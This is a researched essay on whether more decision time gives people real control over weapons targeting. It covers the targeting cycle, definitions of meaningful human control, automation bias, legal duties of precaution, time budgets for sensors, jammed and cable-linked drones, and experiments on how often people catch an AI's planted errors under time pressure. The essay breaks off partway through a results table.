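# When More Decision Time Gives Humans Real Control over Weapons Targeting

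## What human control over targeting means and why time matters

Human control over weapons targeting is the power of people to decide what a weapon attacks and to stop an attack they judge to be wrong. It became a distinct subject in diplomacy and research around 2013, when campaigners, lawyers and engineers began to argue about weapons that pick their own targets. More recently the argument has spread to software that proposes targets to a human officer. Much of the argument is about how long people have to decide. An officer with four seconds to approve an attack can do little except agree or refuse by reflex. Better sensors, longer-range weapons and faster analysis might in principle give that officer more time.

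In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an officer in an operations centre receives a nomination, which is a target that a person or a program proposes for human review. Software has compared drone video with stored images and marked a flatbed truck, standing beside a row of houses, as a rocket launcher. The truck will probably drive off in twelve minutes. Processing the video, sending it, getting a senior commander's approval and flying a missile to the spot take nine minutes, so the officer has three minutes to think. Those three minutes are the usable time, the part of the decision window left for human judgement. The decision window runs from the moment a person can first consider a possible attack to the last moment their decision can still change the outcome.

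Two officers could each have the same three minutes of usable time. One has a still picture with a red box around the truck, a confidence figure of 91 per cent and a button. The other has live video, can call for a second drone, knows from training that this software confuses pipe carriers with launchers, and may refuse without asking anybody. Few people would say that both officers control the attack to the same degree.

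### The targeting cycle

Both officers sit near the end of a long process. Militaries call it the targeting cycle: the sequence of finding, identifying, tracking, approving, attacking and assessing a target. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, described the NATO version after attending targeting courses and exercises and talking to more than fifty practitioners. It has six phases:

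1. The commander turns political guidance into military objectives and tasks.
2. Staff develop targets. They study how the enemy's systems fit together, check the intelligence, test each candidate against the law and the commander's aims, nominate it and rank it.
3. Planners match each target to a weapon or other means and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander gives final approval to the ranked targets and assigns them to units.
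5. The unit plans its mission in detail and carries it out, following a shorter sequence that soldiers know as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.
6. Staff assess the results, which feed back into the objectives.

The phases overlap, staff may return to earlier ones, and the time they take varies widely. Analysing a whole enemy system, such as its air defences, can take many months. Planning attacks in advance in this way is called deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting deals with targets, such as the truck, that appear or that staff identify during operations, too late for the full process. Ekelhof notes that it follows the same steps in compressed form.

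Ekelhof's main argument is that people exercise control throughout this cycle, not just at the final approval. One intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told her that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. Ekelhof does not vouch for the figure, but it is plausible that they do most of the work, because by the time an officer sees a nomination, other people have already decided which area to watch, what counts as a launcher and which intelligence to believe. She also cites research on American drone operations in Pakistan and Afghanistan, which found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the whole engagement process, including planning and training, and not simply on the aircraft.

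Extra time may therefore help more at one stage of the process than at another. Suppose an analyst wrongly labelled the row of houses as a launch site three weeks ago. The officer who reviews the truck will see it parked at a "launch site", and ten more minutes will help only if she can check the basis for that label. An extra hour for the analyst might have done more good. An experienced targeting professional told Ekelhof that "more time has not always equated to greater success", though nearly any American or NATO planner would welcome it. Ekelhof wrote mainly about deliberate targeting, however, and left out self-defence. Crews facing an incoming missile have no elaborate process behind them, and whoever is at the console has a far larger share of the control.

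### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

The software that marked the truck is a decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends targets or actions while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compared the two for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. Autonomous weapons operate only in the attack phase, but decision support can be used at almost any stage of targeting, from drawing up target lists to assessing damage. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, whereas the same error by a decision-support system causes harm only when a person believes the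 output and acts on it.

Users of an autonomous weapon have to make their legal assessments before they activate it, so they must foresee what it will meet. Users of decision support make theirs between the recommendation and the attack. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), by van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO, calls these prior control and real-time control. Prior control allows long deliberation, but the earlier people decide, the less they know about the circumstances. With real-time control, people can see the circumstances but may not have time to weigh them. The paper proposes settling as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for last-minute adjustments. On this view, a crew that has no time to intervene in a guided torpedo's final seconds has not necessarily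 lost control, because people chose the target before launch.

The boundary between the two kinds of system is less firm than the definitions suggest. Operators of the American Patriot air-defence system can run it in a manual mode, in which they order the engagement, or in an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun argue that a military can also cross the boundary less visibly, if its operators passively approve whatever a decision-support system recommends. It is then in effect using an autonomous weapon, whatever the procedures call it. They say that speed and automation bias both push operators towards this kind of approval.

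### What makes control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after a treaty provision on the legal review of new weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the group with putting the idea at the centre of the debate in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy, called for such control over every individual attack. The group said that people need information about the area, the weapon's effects and the reasons for suggesting an object as a target. It also said that a human must take a positive action to start the attack, and that those responsible must answer for the outcome. It added that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that call for "specific timely consideration".

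Article 36 (2016) then set a lower limit. Most people reject a machine that applies force with no human control. A person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control either. This is perfunctory control, and the description does not depend on how long the person has been sitting there. Article 36 proposed four elements of meaningful control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information; timely human judgement and action, with the potential for timely intervention; and accountability.

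Time is therefore one of four elements, and Article 36 did not specify how much is needed. In its paper, Article 36 also warns that although time before an attack lets a commander judge, control weakens the longer a weapon then operates by itself, because people enter and leave the area and the commander's information becomes outdated. A munition that can circle for six hours gives its operator more time for judgement only if she can still see the target area and call the weapon off.

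American officials object to the word "control" and prefer "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of a 2012 Pentagon directive. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation to the United Nations expert talks on autonomous weapons. The delegation held, much as Article 36 does, that an operator who only reflexively approves a system's recommended strikes exercises little judgement, if any. It used the case to argue that direct control and judgement are separate, and that automation can itself carry out a human judgement.

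In 2015, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence scholars, offered a more operational account of human control with three components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. Second, they have enough information to ensure that an attack is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Third, the weapon is designed and tested to be controllable, and its operators are trained to control it. None of the components explicitly includes time, but an informed, conscious decision requires some because a person has to take the information in. Extra minutes at the screen cannot replace design, testing and training, which happen months before the attack.

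In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined human control with less emphasis on how long the operator has to decide. Their tracking condition requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts around it. If the presence of a family is a reason to hold fire, a family's arrival must affect what the weapon does. Their tracing condition requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one human, in design or in use, who understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it. A very fast system could meet both conditions. An officer who has hours to decide but no idea how the software reaches its scores would not supply the understanding that tracing requires. On this account, time is useful only so far as it helps human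 reasons and understanding affect the outcome.

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and a campaigner against autonomous weapons, approached the matter from the operator's seat. In 2014 he described five levels of human supervision:

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program provides a list of targets and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve it before the attack.
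4. A program selects the target and a human has a restricted time in which to veto.
5. A program selects the target and starts the attack without human involvement.

At level 3 (consent), an attack happens only if a person approves it, while at level 4 (veto), it proceeds unless a person stops it. If an officer has three minutes to decide and is still unsure at the end, the attack does not happen under level 3 but goes ahead under level 4. Level 4 is the only level with a time limit in its definition, and Sharkey rejected it partly because a short veto period leaves no time for doubt. He also rejected level 3, because people who approve a machine's single choice tend to stop looking for evidence against it. He accepted level 2 only where the human has full awareness of the situation and enough time to deliberate on the target, the need for the attack and its likely side effects. His ranking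 therefore depends partly on a psychological claim that experiments can test.

Van Diggelen and colleagues are the most direct of these writers about time. They say control is meaningful only when the human has enough time to decide and to become aware of the context. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, objected to the vocabulary of "control" at a 2023 conference panel, summarised by Woodcock (2023) in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*. She argued that it turns a matter of circumstance into a yes-or-no question and assumes a human who judges independently of the machine. She pointed out that a user with one hour will interact with a decision-support system quite differently from a user with three or five. Her objection is a good reason to treat control as a matter of degree, but a working definition is still possible: meaningful human control means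 that people have the information, time, understanding and authority to decide on an attack and to prevent it.

### Automation bias and situation awareness

Sharkey's objection to level 3 describes automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite available evidence against it. Psychologists distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the officer approves the truck although the video shows pipes on its bed. In an error of omission, the person misses something because the machine did not flag it, such as children in the yard next door. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and develops the laws of war, observes in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that overreliance is especially likely when the output fits what the user already expected.

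The words "available evidence" matter in that definition. Following a system that is usually right can be sensible, and an officer who has only a still picture and a score has no contrary evidence to neglect. She needs more information, whereas another camera would not help an officer who already has the live video open and does not look at it. More time might help either officer, or it might help neither.

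In the 1990s, the engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. In the example, the officer perceives a truck, two men and a long object. She understands, or fails to understand, that the men are unloading irrigation pipe. She anticipates that a school bus will pass within five minutes. Perceiving may take seconds, but anticipating often requires having watched the place for a while, which a reviewer who joins at the moment of the alert has not done.

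Software can improve this awareness or damage it. Ekelhof thinks that good use of such technology could help people understand the battlefield better and even increase their control. She also warns that a program that selects which data to show shapes the user's awareness before any review begins. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that a person who is handed a decision without the time or awareness to make it was never in control and becomes a scapegoat for faults in the design.

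### The duty to take feasible precautions

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that expanded the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage, and they must cancel or suspend one if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The advocacy group Article 36 reads these rules as addressing humans, who therefore have to apply legal judgement to each attack and need some means of acting on it in time. The ICRC likewise holds that people must make these legal determinations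 and cannot transfer responsibility for them to a machine.

The Protocol does not define "feasible". Lawyers commonly borrow the definition in a 1980 treaty on incendiary weapons, under which feasible precautions are those that are practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances ruling at the time, both humanitarian and military. The time available is one of those circumstances. If the attacker has three minutes to decide, sending for a second drone that is fifteen minutes away is not a feasible precaution against misidentifying the truck. With forty minutes it may well be, and so may calling someone who knows the village. A longer decision window can therefore create a legal duty to make a check that the attacker would otherwise have been free to skip.

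No treaty sets a minimum decision time. At the panel that Woodcock summarised, Neil Davison, a policy adviser at the ICRC, asked whether humanitarian law's requirement for human judgement in effect limits how fast these systems can operate, but he left the question open. The ICRC has written that militaries should preserve sufficient time and space for human deliberation, and that relying solely on one system's output is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess the available information. It also points to tactical patience, which means deliberately delaying an attack to learn more or to reduce the risk to civilians. American military guidance recognises tactical patience as a way to prevent civilian casualties.

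Waiting can also endanger people. If the truck is a launcher, its crew may fire while the officer waits, and the rockets may harm people in their path. Information also goes out of date, so a careful judgement made at noon may be wrong by one o'clock. A long delay therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone was protected.

### The question about time

Some judgements take time. The officer has to watch the men beside the truck to understand what they are doing, and she has to wait for a second source to respond before she can check the software's label against it. In other cases, such as the torpedo, people can make the judgements beforehand, so the seconds before impact matter much less.

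More time alone may not be enough to give the officer real control. If the truck really is carrying irrigation pipe and she has only the still picture, then after thirty minutes instead of three she still has the same picture, score and button. With live video as well, she may see the pipes if she looks and knows the software well enough to doubt it. But if only a colonel may refuse a nomination, and the colonel is not answering, the missile may still be launched. Whether her extra minutes could have saved the people in the row of houses therefore depends on her information, understanding and authority.

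## Working out how much time a new sensor or link gives the human

The officer had three minutes to decide about the truck because it would leave in twelve minutes, and processing, sending, approval and flight took nine. New equipment gives her more time if it lengthens the twelve minutes, shortens the nine, or lets her change her mind while the missile is in the air. A radar's range or a program's speed is only one of the figures needed to work out how much time she has.

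### The time budget

For an approaching threat, such as a missile flying towards a ship, the sum is:

*usable time = (detection distance ÷ closing speed) − (processing + transmission + approval + weapon response)*

Closing speed is how fast the gap between the missile and the ship shrinks. Processing is the time the sensor and its software need to turn a signal into a track on a screen, and transmission is the time the track takes to reach the person who decides. Approval is the wait for anyone else whose permission that person needs. Weapon response is the time from the order to fire until the defending weapon takes effect. The truck isn't approaching anyone, so the time until it drives off replaces the division.

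In an invented example, a missile flies at 300 metres per second, 5 metres above the sea. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water can detect it only within about 27.6 km, because the curve of the Earth hides it beyond that distance. The missile arrives 92 seconds after it comes into view. If an aircraft carries the radar to a little over 2,000 metres, it can detect the missile at about 200 km, which gives 667 seconds of warning. If the fixed steps take 70 seconds in both cases, the captain has 22 seconds of usable time with the ship's radar and 597 with the aircraft's. The detection distance grows about sevenfold but the usable time grows 27-fold, because the fixed steps take up about three quarters of the 92 seconds and only about a tenth of the 667.

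If a faster missile approaches at 600 metres per second, the ship's radar gives 46 seconds of warning, so the crew cannot complete the 70 seconds of fixed steps. The aircraft's radar still leaves 263 seconds after those steps.

Detection distance can also overstate how much time a sensor gives the crew. They may see a dot at 200 km but be unable to tell it from an airliner until it is 80 km away. From that point they have 267 seconds, or 197 after the fixed steps. They can still use the earlier minutes to call the aircraft by radio or send a fighter to look.

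The captain's superiors may also add steps once they know there is time for them. In the last column below, headquarters requires confirmation of the track by a second sensor, which takes 120 seconds, and then the fleet commander's consent, which takes another 180.

| Seconds | Ship's radar, 27.6 km | Aircraft's radar, 200 km | 200 km with added steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before arrival | 92 | 667 | 667 |
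| Processing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Transmission | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second sensor | – | – | 120 |
| Approval | 25 | 25 | 205 |
| Weapon response | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Usable time** | **22** | **597** | **297** |

The new steps use 300 of the 575 seconds that the aircraft's radar gained. Another 275 seconds of procedure would leave the captain with no more time than she had before the radar was added. Whether the steps are worthwhile depends on what they contribute. The two minutes for a second sensor are worthwhile if it shows an airliner, but a fleet commander who looks at the same dot on the same screen may add little except delay. If the commander considers the case while the second sensor is working, the two steps together take 180 seconds instead of 300, and the captain keeps 417.

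### Where the extra time comes from

Early in the Cold War, the United States built an arc of radar stations from the Canadian Arctic to Iceland to give the president an hour or more of warning of a bomber attack, according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. The bombers were slow, and their commanders could recall them. Ballistic missiles cut the warning to minutes. Satellites now detect a launch within seconds, so a better launch detector could add very little time. Any large gain would have to come from detecting preparations for a launch.

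Persistent observation, by contrast, lets the officer start thinking about the truck before the software marks it. If a drone has circled over the row of houses since morning, she can also compare what she sees with what happened there earlier. This builds what militaries call a pattern of life, a picture of who is normally present in an area and when and how they move. Stewart and Hinds, a military adviser and a legal adviser at the ICRC, point out that nobody can speed this up, because it takes as long as civilians take to go about their day. They cite the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians. The general responsible for the region said afterwards that "we did not have the luxury of time to develop pattern of life". Stewart and Hinds argue that older video would not have made up for this, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed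 how people in the city behaved.

The best-known official case for the other sources of time is *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a United States working paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It argues that soldiers who come under fire have to respond at once and so have less time to take precautions for civilians. Remotely piloted aircraft and ground robots can scout ahead of a patrol and keep the soldiers farther from the enemy. With fewer people in danger, the force can exercise tactical patience.

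Distance therefore lengthens the time a force can safely wait, even though the enemy moves just as fast. The benefit depends on who is in danger. If the truck really is a launcher and its rockets can reach a town, having the drone's crew 500 km away does not make the town any safer.

Defences that absorb the first attack can protect the town too. The American paper's example is C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. According to the paper, it can provide "additional time to develop a considered response". If the gun destroys the rocket, the commander no longer has to hit the launcher within seconds to save lives, and can find out whether it stands in a school yard. This time comes from automating the decision to fire the gun, which must be made far too quickly for anyone to deliberate. That seems a reasonable exchange when the automatic shot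 is at a mortar bomb and the slower decision concerns a place where people live. The commander has the extra time only while the gun has ammunition and hits most of the incoming fire.

Faster analysis shortens the steps before the decision. According to the United States, software had cut the time needed to estimate likely civilian harm from hours or days to minutes, and AI could find objects of interest in surveillance video, freeing analysts for work that needs judgement. The paper also mentions a microphone system that locates the source of gunfire in less than a second. If the officer's staff save ten minutes, she may get all ten for her decision, unless her commanders use them to attack more targets.

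She may also get none of them. Suppose that the harm estimate takes 40 minutes and that a second drone, which she needs anyway, takes 30 minutes to arrive. The staff can do the estimate while they wait for the drone. Software that cuts the estimate to five minutes then saves only ten minutes, because everyone still has to wait for the drone. A supplier who timed only the estimate would claim a saving of 35 minutes.

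The American paper doesn't measure how much time commanders gained from any of these systems, or report what they did with it. It also argues for such technologies, concluding that governments should encourage them "rather than trying to stigmatize or ban" them. The mechanisms are plausible, and a military could check each one by timing its own crews.

### Links that stay open after launch

In the budget above, the captain's decision ends when she fires. If she can still redirect or abort the weapon in flight, most of the flight time no longer has to be subtracted, because she can use it to change the outcome. Suppose the missile's flight took four of the officer's nine minutes. With a working link and a picture from the missile's camera, she could keep watching the truck for nearly four minutes after launch and steer the missile into an empty field if she saw pipes.

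Some weapons do not allow this at all. Hays (2026) notes in *On the Precipice* that in the American nuclear force, commanders can recall bombers, but nobody can disable an intercontinental missile once it has left its silo. For smaller weapons, American policy calls for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to finish an engagement within the time the commander intended. If they cannot, they are to terminate it or seek further input from the operator, and seeking input requires a link that still works.

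The war in Ukraine is the largest current test of such links. Both armies jam the radio signals that connect small attack drones to their pilots, and defenders have good reason to put jammers near what they want to protect. A pilot may therefore lose the video in the last part of the flight, when the camera is close enough to show what the target is. The drone's behavior then depends on decisions people made before launch.

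Fibre-optic drones avoid the problem by unrolling a cable, thinner than a fishing line, that carries commands and video. The Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* dates their first use at scale to August 2024, when Russia sent them against Ukrainian forces in its Kursk region. The drones have no radio link to jam, and the pilot keeps a clear picture at ranges above 30 km. At an assumed 20 metres per second, a 30 km flight takes 25 minutes, and the pilot can turn the drone away for almost all of that time. The defender can still cut the cable or attack the pilot.

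Cable-controlled drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026). *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) reports that reels of that length are on sale in Russia, though this doesn't prove that a drone can carry one that far in combat. Cost is one limit on cable use. *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (UA.News) cites a Financial Times report that good fibre has risen from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, so the cable for a 30 km drone can cost almost $1,000. Some makers are returning to wireless control or turning to Starlink satellite terminals, which cost about $300. Russia has also extended radio control to 175 km with mesh networks, in which each node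 passes the signal to the next, according to *Russia Extends Drone Control Range to 175 km Using Mesh Networks* (Militarnyi, 2026).

The switch to cable is good evidence that jamming takes control away from pilots and that a secure link restores it. It is weak evidence of restraint, because both armies buy the cable to hit more targets. To judge its effect on human control, we would need to know how often pilots with a clear picture call off an attack, and how often pilots on radio lose the link before they could have done so. Until a military has those figures for its own weapons, it should calculate the time budget with and without the link, and not rely on the longer result wherever the enemy jams.

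The attacker's cable also leaves the defender less time, because a drone that sends no radio signal is harder to detect and may come much closer before anyone notices it. *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (NV, 2026) cites an adviser to Ukraine's president who calls the newest Russian models hard to detect. Ukraine has responded with a gun turret that finds and tracks incoming drones by itself, so that its operator only has to press a button once to authorise the shot, according to *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym* (Forsal.pl). The Russian pilot's longer control has therefore helped to reduce the Ukrainian gunner's role to a single press, although the gunner is at least firing at a machine and not a person.

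### Whether checking uses up the time AI saves

Nuclear early warning is the hardest case for the time budget, because the warning is short and a mistake could kill millions. According to War on the Rocks, a missile's flight takes between eight and 35 minutes, depending on its path. Satellites detect the launch within seconds. Ground radars track the missile independently once it rises over their horizon, and NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, weighs both sets of data against current intelligence before it alerts political leaders. *False warning of a nuclear missile attack on the United States* (Unredacted, 2012) quotes a memoir in which the former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that in 1979 the president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

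Several writers hope that AI could lengthen decision time. Hays argues that, if designed and operated well, it could make warning data clearer and more certain, allowing longer conferences among more decision-makers. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect that software combining data from many sensors will reduce false alarms and confirm real threats sooner. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that if AI in early warning can extend decision time, it could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation.

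Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt that the condition holds. They accept that leaders need as much time as possible, but argue that people must spend extra time checking what the AI tells them, and that this may cancel the time saved or even exceed it. They offer three reasons:

- A high accuracy score is a statistic about many cases. It cannot show whether today's alarm is one of the rare errors, and since a single false alarm could start a nuclear war, people have to check every alarm.
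- Researchers who deliberately try to fool AI systems have found errors that a human observer would easily avoid. A warning system might make errors of this kind, and its users could not predict which.
- To judge whether an alarm is true, people may need to know the reasons behind it. Systems based on machine learning often make those reasons hard to recover, and the search for them takes more time.

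The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it leaves out the checking that people already do. Saltini and colleagues note that the American system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect a threat. AI causes a loss only to the extent that it requires more checking than this. If *A* is the time for analysis and *V* the time for verification, the gain from AI is:

*gain = (A before − A after) − (V after − V before)*

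If AI cuts the analysis from three minutes to one, but the staff then need two and a half minutes of additional checks, the leaders lose 30 seconds of decision time. If the AI instead resolves doubts that the staff used to settle by hand, verification gets shorter too, and the leaders gain more than two minutes. Amoroso and colleagues assume that verification will grow, whereas Hays expects greater clarity, but neither gives an argument that settles the question.

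A false alarm in 1979 gives a rough idea of how long verification takes. On 9 November, test data simulating a missile attack entered NORAD's live computer system. The Air Force Historical Foundation says that NORAD was confident no attack was under way eight minutes after the data appeared. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that it took six minutes for satellite data to fail to confirm any missiles, though it may be counting from a later moment. If the president had to wait for the check before he began to think, either delay would use up most or all of his three to seven minutes. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Defence Secretary Harold Brown later told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable and that "human safeguards" would keep them under control.

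A second case lends some support to Hays. In March 1980, sensors detected missile launches from the Kuril Islands, and one missile's possible impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told the president's national security adviser that the resulting conference ended after five minutes, once officials knew that both missiles would land on Kamchatka, in the Soviet Union. Software that predicted the landing points sooner might have ended the conference in two minutes. Such software would not have helped with the 1979 alarm, because the computer was at fault and people needed evidence that had not passed through it. An AI that combines data from every sensor into one assessment could make such evidence harder to get, unless the staff can still see each sensor's data separately.

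Faster processing alone would probably help less than its advocates hope, because the satellites already take only seconds and no software can make a missile rise over a radar's horizon sooner. Reducing the time people spend resolving ambiguity is more promising, and experiments could measure that time. Warning crews could work through the same recorded and simulated events with and without the AI. The events would include real attacks, harmless launches, sensor faults and errors by the AI itself. Observers would record how long each crew took to reach an assessment it was willing to pass on, how much of that time went on checking, how many minutes the leaders had left, and how many false alarms and missed launches there were.

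The AI would have to give leaders more time without increasing errors, and the results from events in which it was wrong would matter most. An average could hide those results. For example, a system might save two minutes in each of 999 events but lose eight minutes in the thousandth, when someone is about to recommend retaliation. If crews saved time only because they stopped checking, the extra minutes would not increase human control.

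Even a good trial would not fully answer the first objection. To be 95 per cent confident that a system errs less than once in ten thousand events, testers need about thirty thousand events in a row without an error. Real missile warnings are far too rare for that. Simulations can supply that many events, but they test only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to simulate. American practice may not provide an answer soon either. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) describes AI in nuclear operations as "taking a back seat" to the Pentagon's other uses of it.

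### Judgement in the earlier steps

Stewart and Hinds, who have military experience as a New Zealand Army officer and an Australian reservist respectively, argue that slowing down helps people see more, understand more and develop more options at every stage of an attack, including those before the final decision. They therefore object to treating analysis as a delay before the real decision, as the discussion so far has done. If they are right, claiming that AI creates tactical patience by speeding up the steps before firing risks oversimplifying how targeting works.

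The main example is planning. Staff learn about the enemy, the civilians and the alternatives by working through a plan. If software gives them a finished plan, they may have more time to look at it but understand it less. Slower preparation also gives other units time to move into position, commanders time to warn civilians, and civilians time to take shelter. If an officer receives all the spare time at the end, it may be too late to arrange any of this.

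This fits Ekelhof's finding that people exercise control throughout the targeting cycle, and it is a serious problem for any budget that counts only the last officer's minutes. Suppose two analysts used to watch video of the truck and the houses at the same time, for 40 minutes each. Software now picks out clips, and they need only five minutes each. The officer gains 35 minutes and has 38 instead of three. But the total time the three people spend on the case has fallen from 83 minutes to 48, and much of what remains goes to scenes the software selected.

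The objection is weaker when the earlier step involved no judgement. If the analysts spent 35 of their 40 minutes waiting for a file to upload, a faster connection gives the officer that time without reducing anyone's understanding. Many steps combine judgement with work that needs none. A program can calculate the blast from a given warhead faster than a person and probably better, but somebody still has to decide how many people are likely to be in the houses at that hour. The American paper also notes that faster estimates can be more frequent, so the staff could repeat the calculation when a bus stops beside the truck. Whether they will depends on what work their commanders give them in the time the software saves.

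A useful time budget for the truck would therefore list the analysts' minutes next to the officer's and record what each looked at. If the clips leave out the yard next door, the officer can use some of her 38 minutes to watch the rest of the video, as long as somebody kept it and she knows it exists.

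## How much time people need to catch a machine's mistake

How likely is the officer to notice the pipes in three minutes, and how much more likely in 38? Psychologists have studied smaller versions of this question since at least 2009. They give people advice from a program, some of it deliberately wrong, and vary how long they have to answer.

The most useful result of such an experiment is the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that human reviewers detect and reject. This rate can be very low even when most decisions are right. Suppose software marks 1,000 trucks as launchers and is right about 950 of them. An officer who approves every attack is right 95 per cent of the time, but her catch rate is zero because she rejects none of the 50 wrong recommendations.

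### Accuracy can fall as people catch more errors

Some early experiments seem to show that people do better with less time. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with help from a diagnostic aid. Those in a hurry depended on the aid more than those who had time to evaluate its advice. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

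*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes an earlier experiment by Rice and Keller in which people who had enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, people followed the aid and did at least as well as it would have done alone. Tunstall and Rice then found that time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find.

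These results concern overall accuracy, which depends on the catch rate and also on how often people reject good advice:

*share of right decisions = r × (1 − f) + (1 − r) × c*

Here *r* is the share of recommendations that are right, *c* is the catch rate, and *f* is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hurried officer catches 20 per cent of the software's errors and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the real launchers. Out of the 1,000 trucks, she attacks 40 harmless ones and lets 19 launchers go. With more time she catches 60 per cent of the errors but wrongly rejects 6 per cent of the real launchers, so she attacks 20 harmless trucks and lets 57 launchers go. Her accuracy falls from 94.1 to 92.3 per cent, although she attacks half as many harmless trucks. If the software were right only 60 per cent of the time, the same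 change would raise her accuracy from 67 to 80 per cent.

An experimenter who counts both mistakes equally would therefore prefer the hurried officer when the software is good. A commander might not, because the two mistakes harm different people. A launcher that gets away may fire on a town, so the commander needs to know *c* and *f* separately, and a single accuracy score combines them.

### What less time does to the catch rate

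Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, came close to measuring how often people catch a machine's mistakes. They asked 47 people, recruited online, to predict whether a school student would pass or fail a class. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as absences, past failures and the parents' jobs. After 15 practice cases, they judged 36 more, this time with a prediction from an AI that the researchers had described as 85 per cent accurate. In eight of these cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case and could not move on early. They rejected 48 per cent of the reversed predictions with 10 seconds and 67 per cent with 25.

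The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per second, so the gain from the additional 15 seconds might have been as small as 1.5 points or as large as 27.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, put people under time pressure without enforcing a limit. Participants played doctors who chose medicines for sick aliens by applying written rules to a list of symptoms. Some received an AI recommendation with a brief reason. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise a wrong or second-best one. In an experiment with 316 people in eight groups, half the groups saw a timer that suggested spending no more than 60 seconds on each alien.

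Among people who saw the AI's advice from the start, the timer cut the average time per case from 76 seconds to 41. When the advice was wrong or second-best, people gave a different answer 59 per cent of the time without the timer and 41 per cent with it. The average score fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.74, because people with the timer also followed the AI more often when it was right. The score alone therefore understates the harm done by the time pressure.

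Two further experiments point the same way, according to *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). Rieger and Manzey gave people either 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. People performed worse with less time, whether or not they had a decision aid, and those with the aid accepted many of its errors. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had participants accept or reject automated advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. Participants caught fewer of the errors in that advice when they had 12 seconds instead of 25.

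*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009), by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, describes an older experiment with a task closer to targeting. Participants matched missiles to missions under timing requirements that changed towards the end. After the change, they used the automation significantly more often, but their way of solving the problem didn't change significantly. People can evidently ask a machine for more help without giving up their own method, so how often they use it is a poor measure of how often they catch its mistakes.

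| Experiment | Task | Time per case | Result with less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues | Predict students' results | 25 s or 10 s | Rejected 48% of planted errors, down from 67% |
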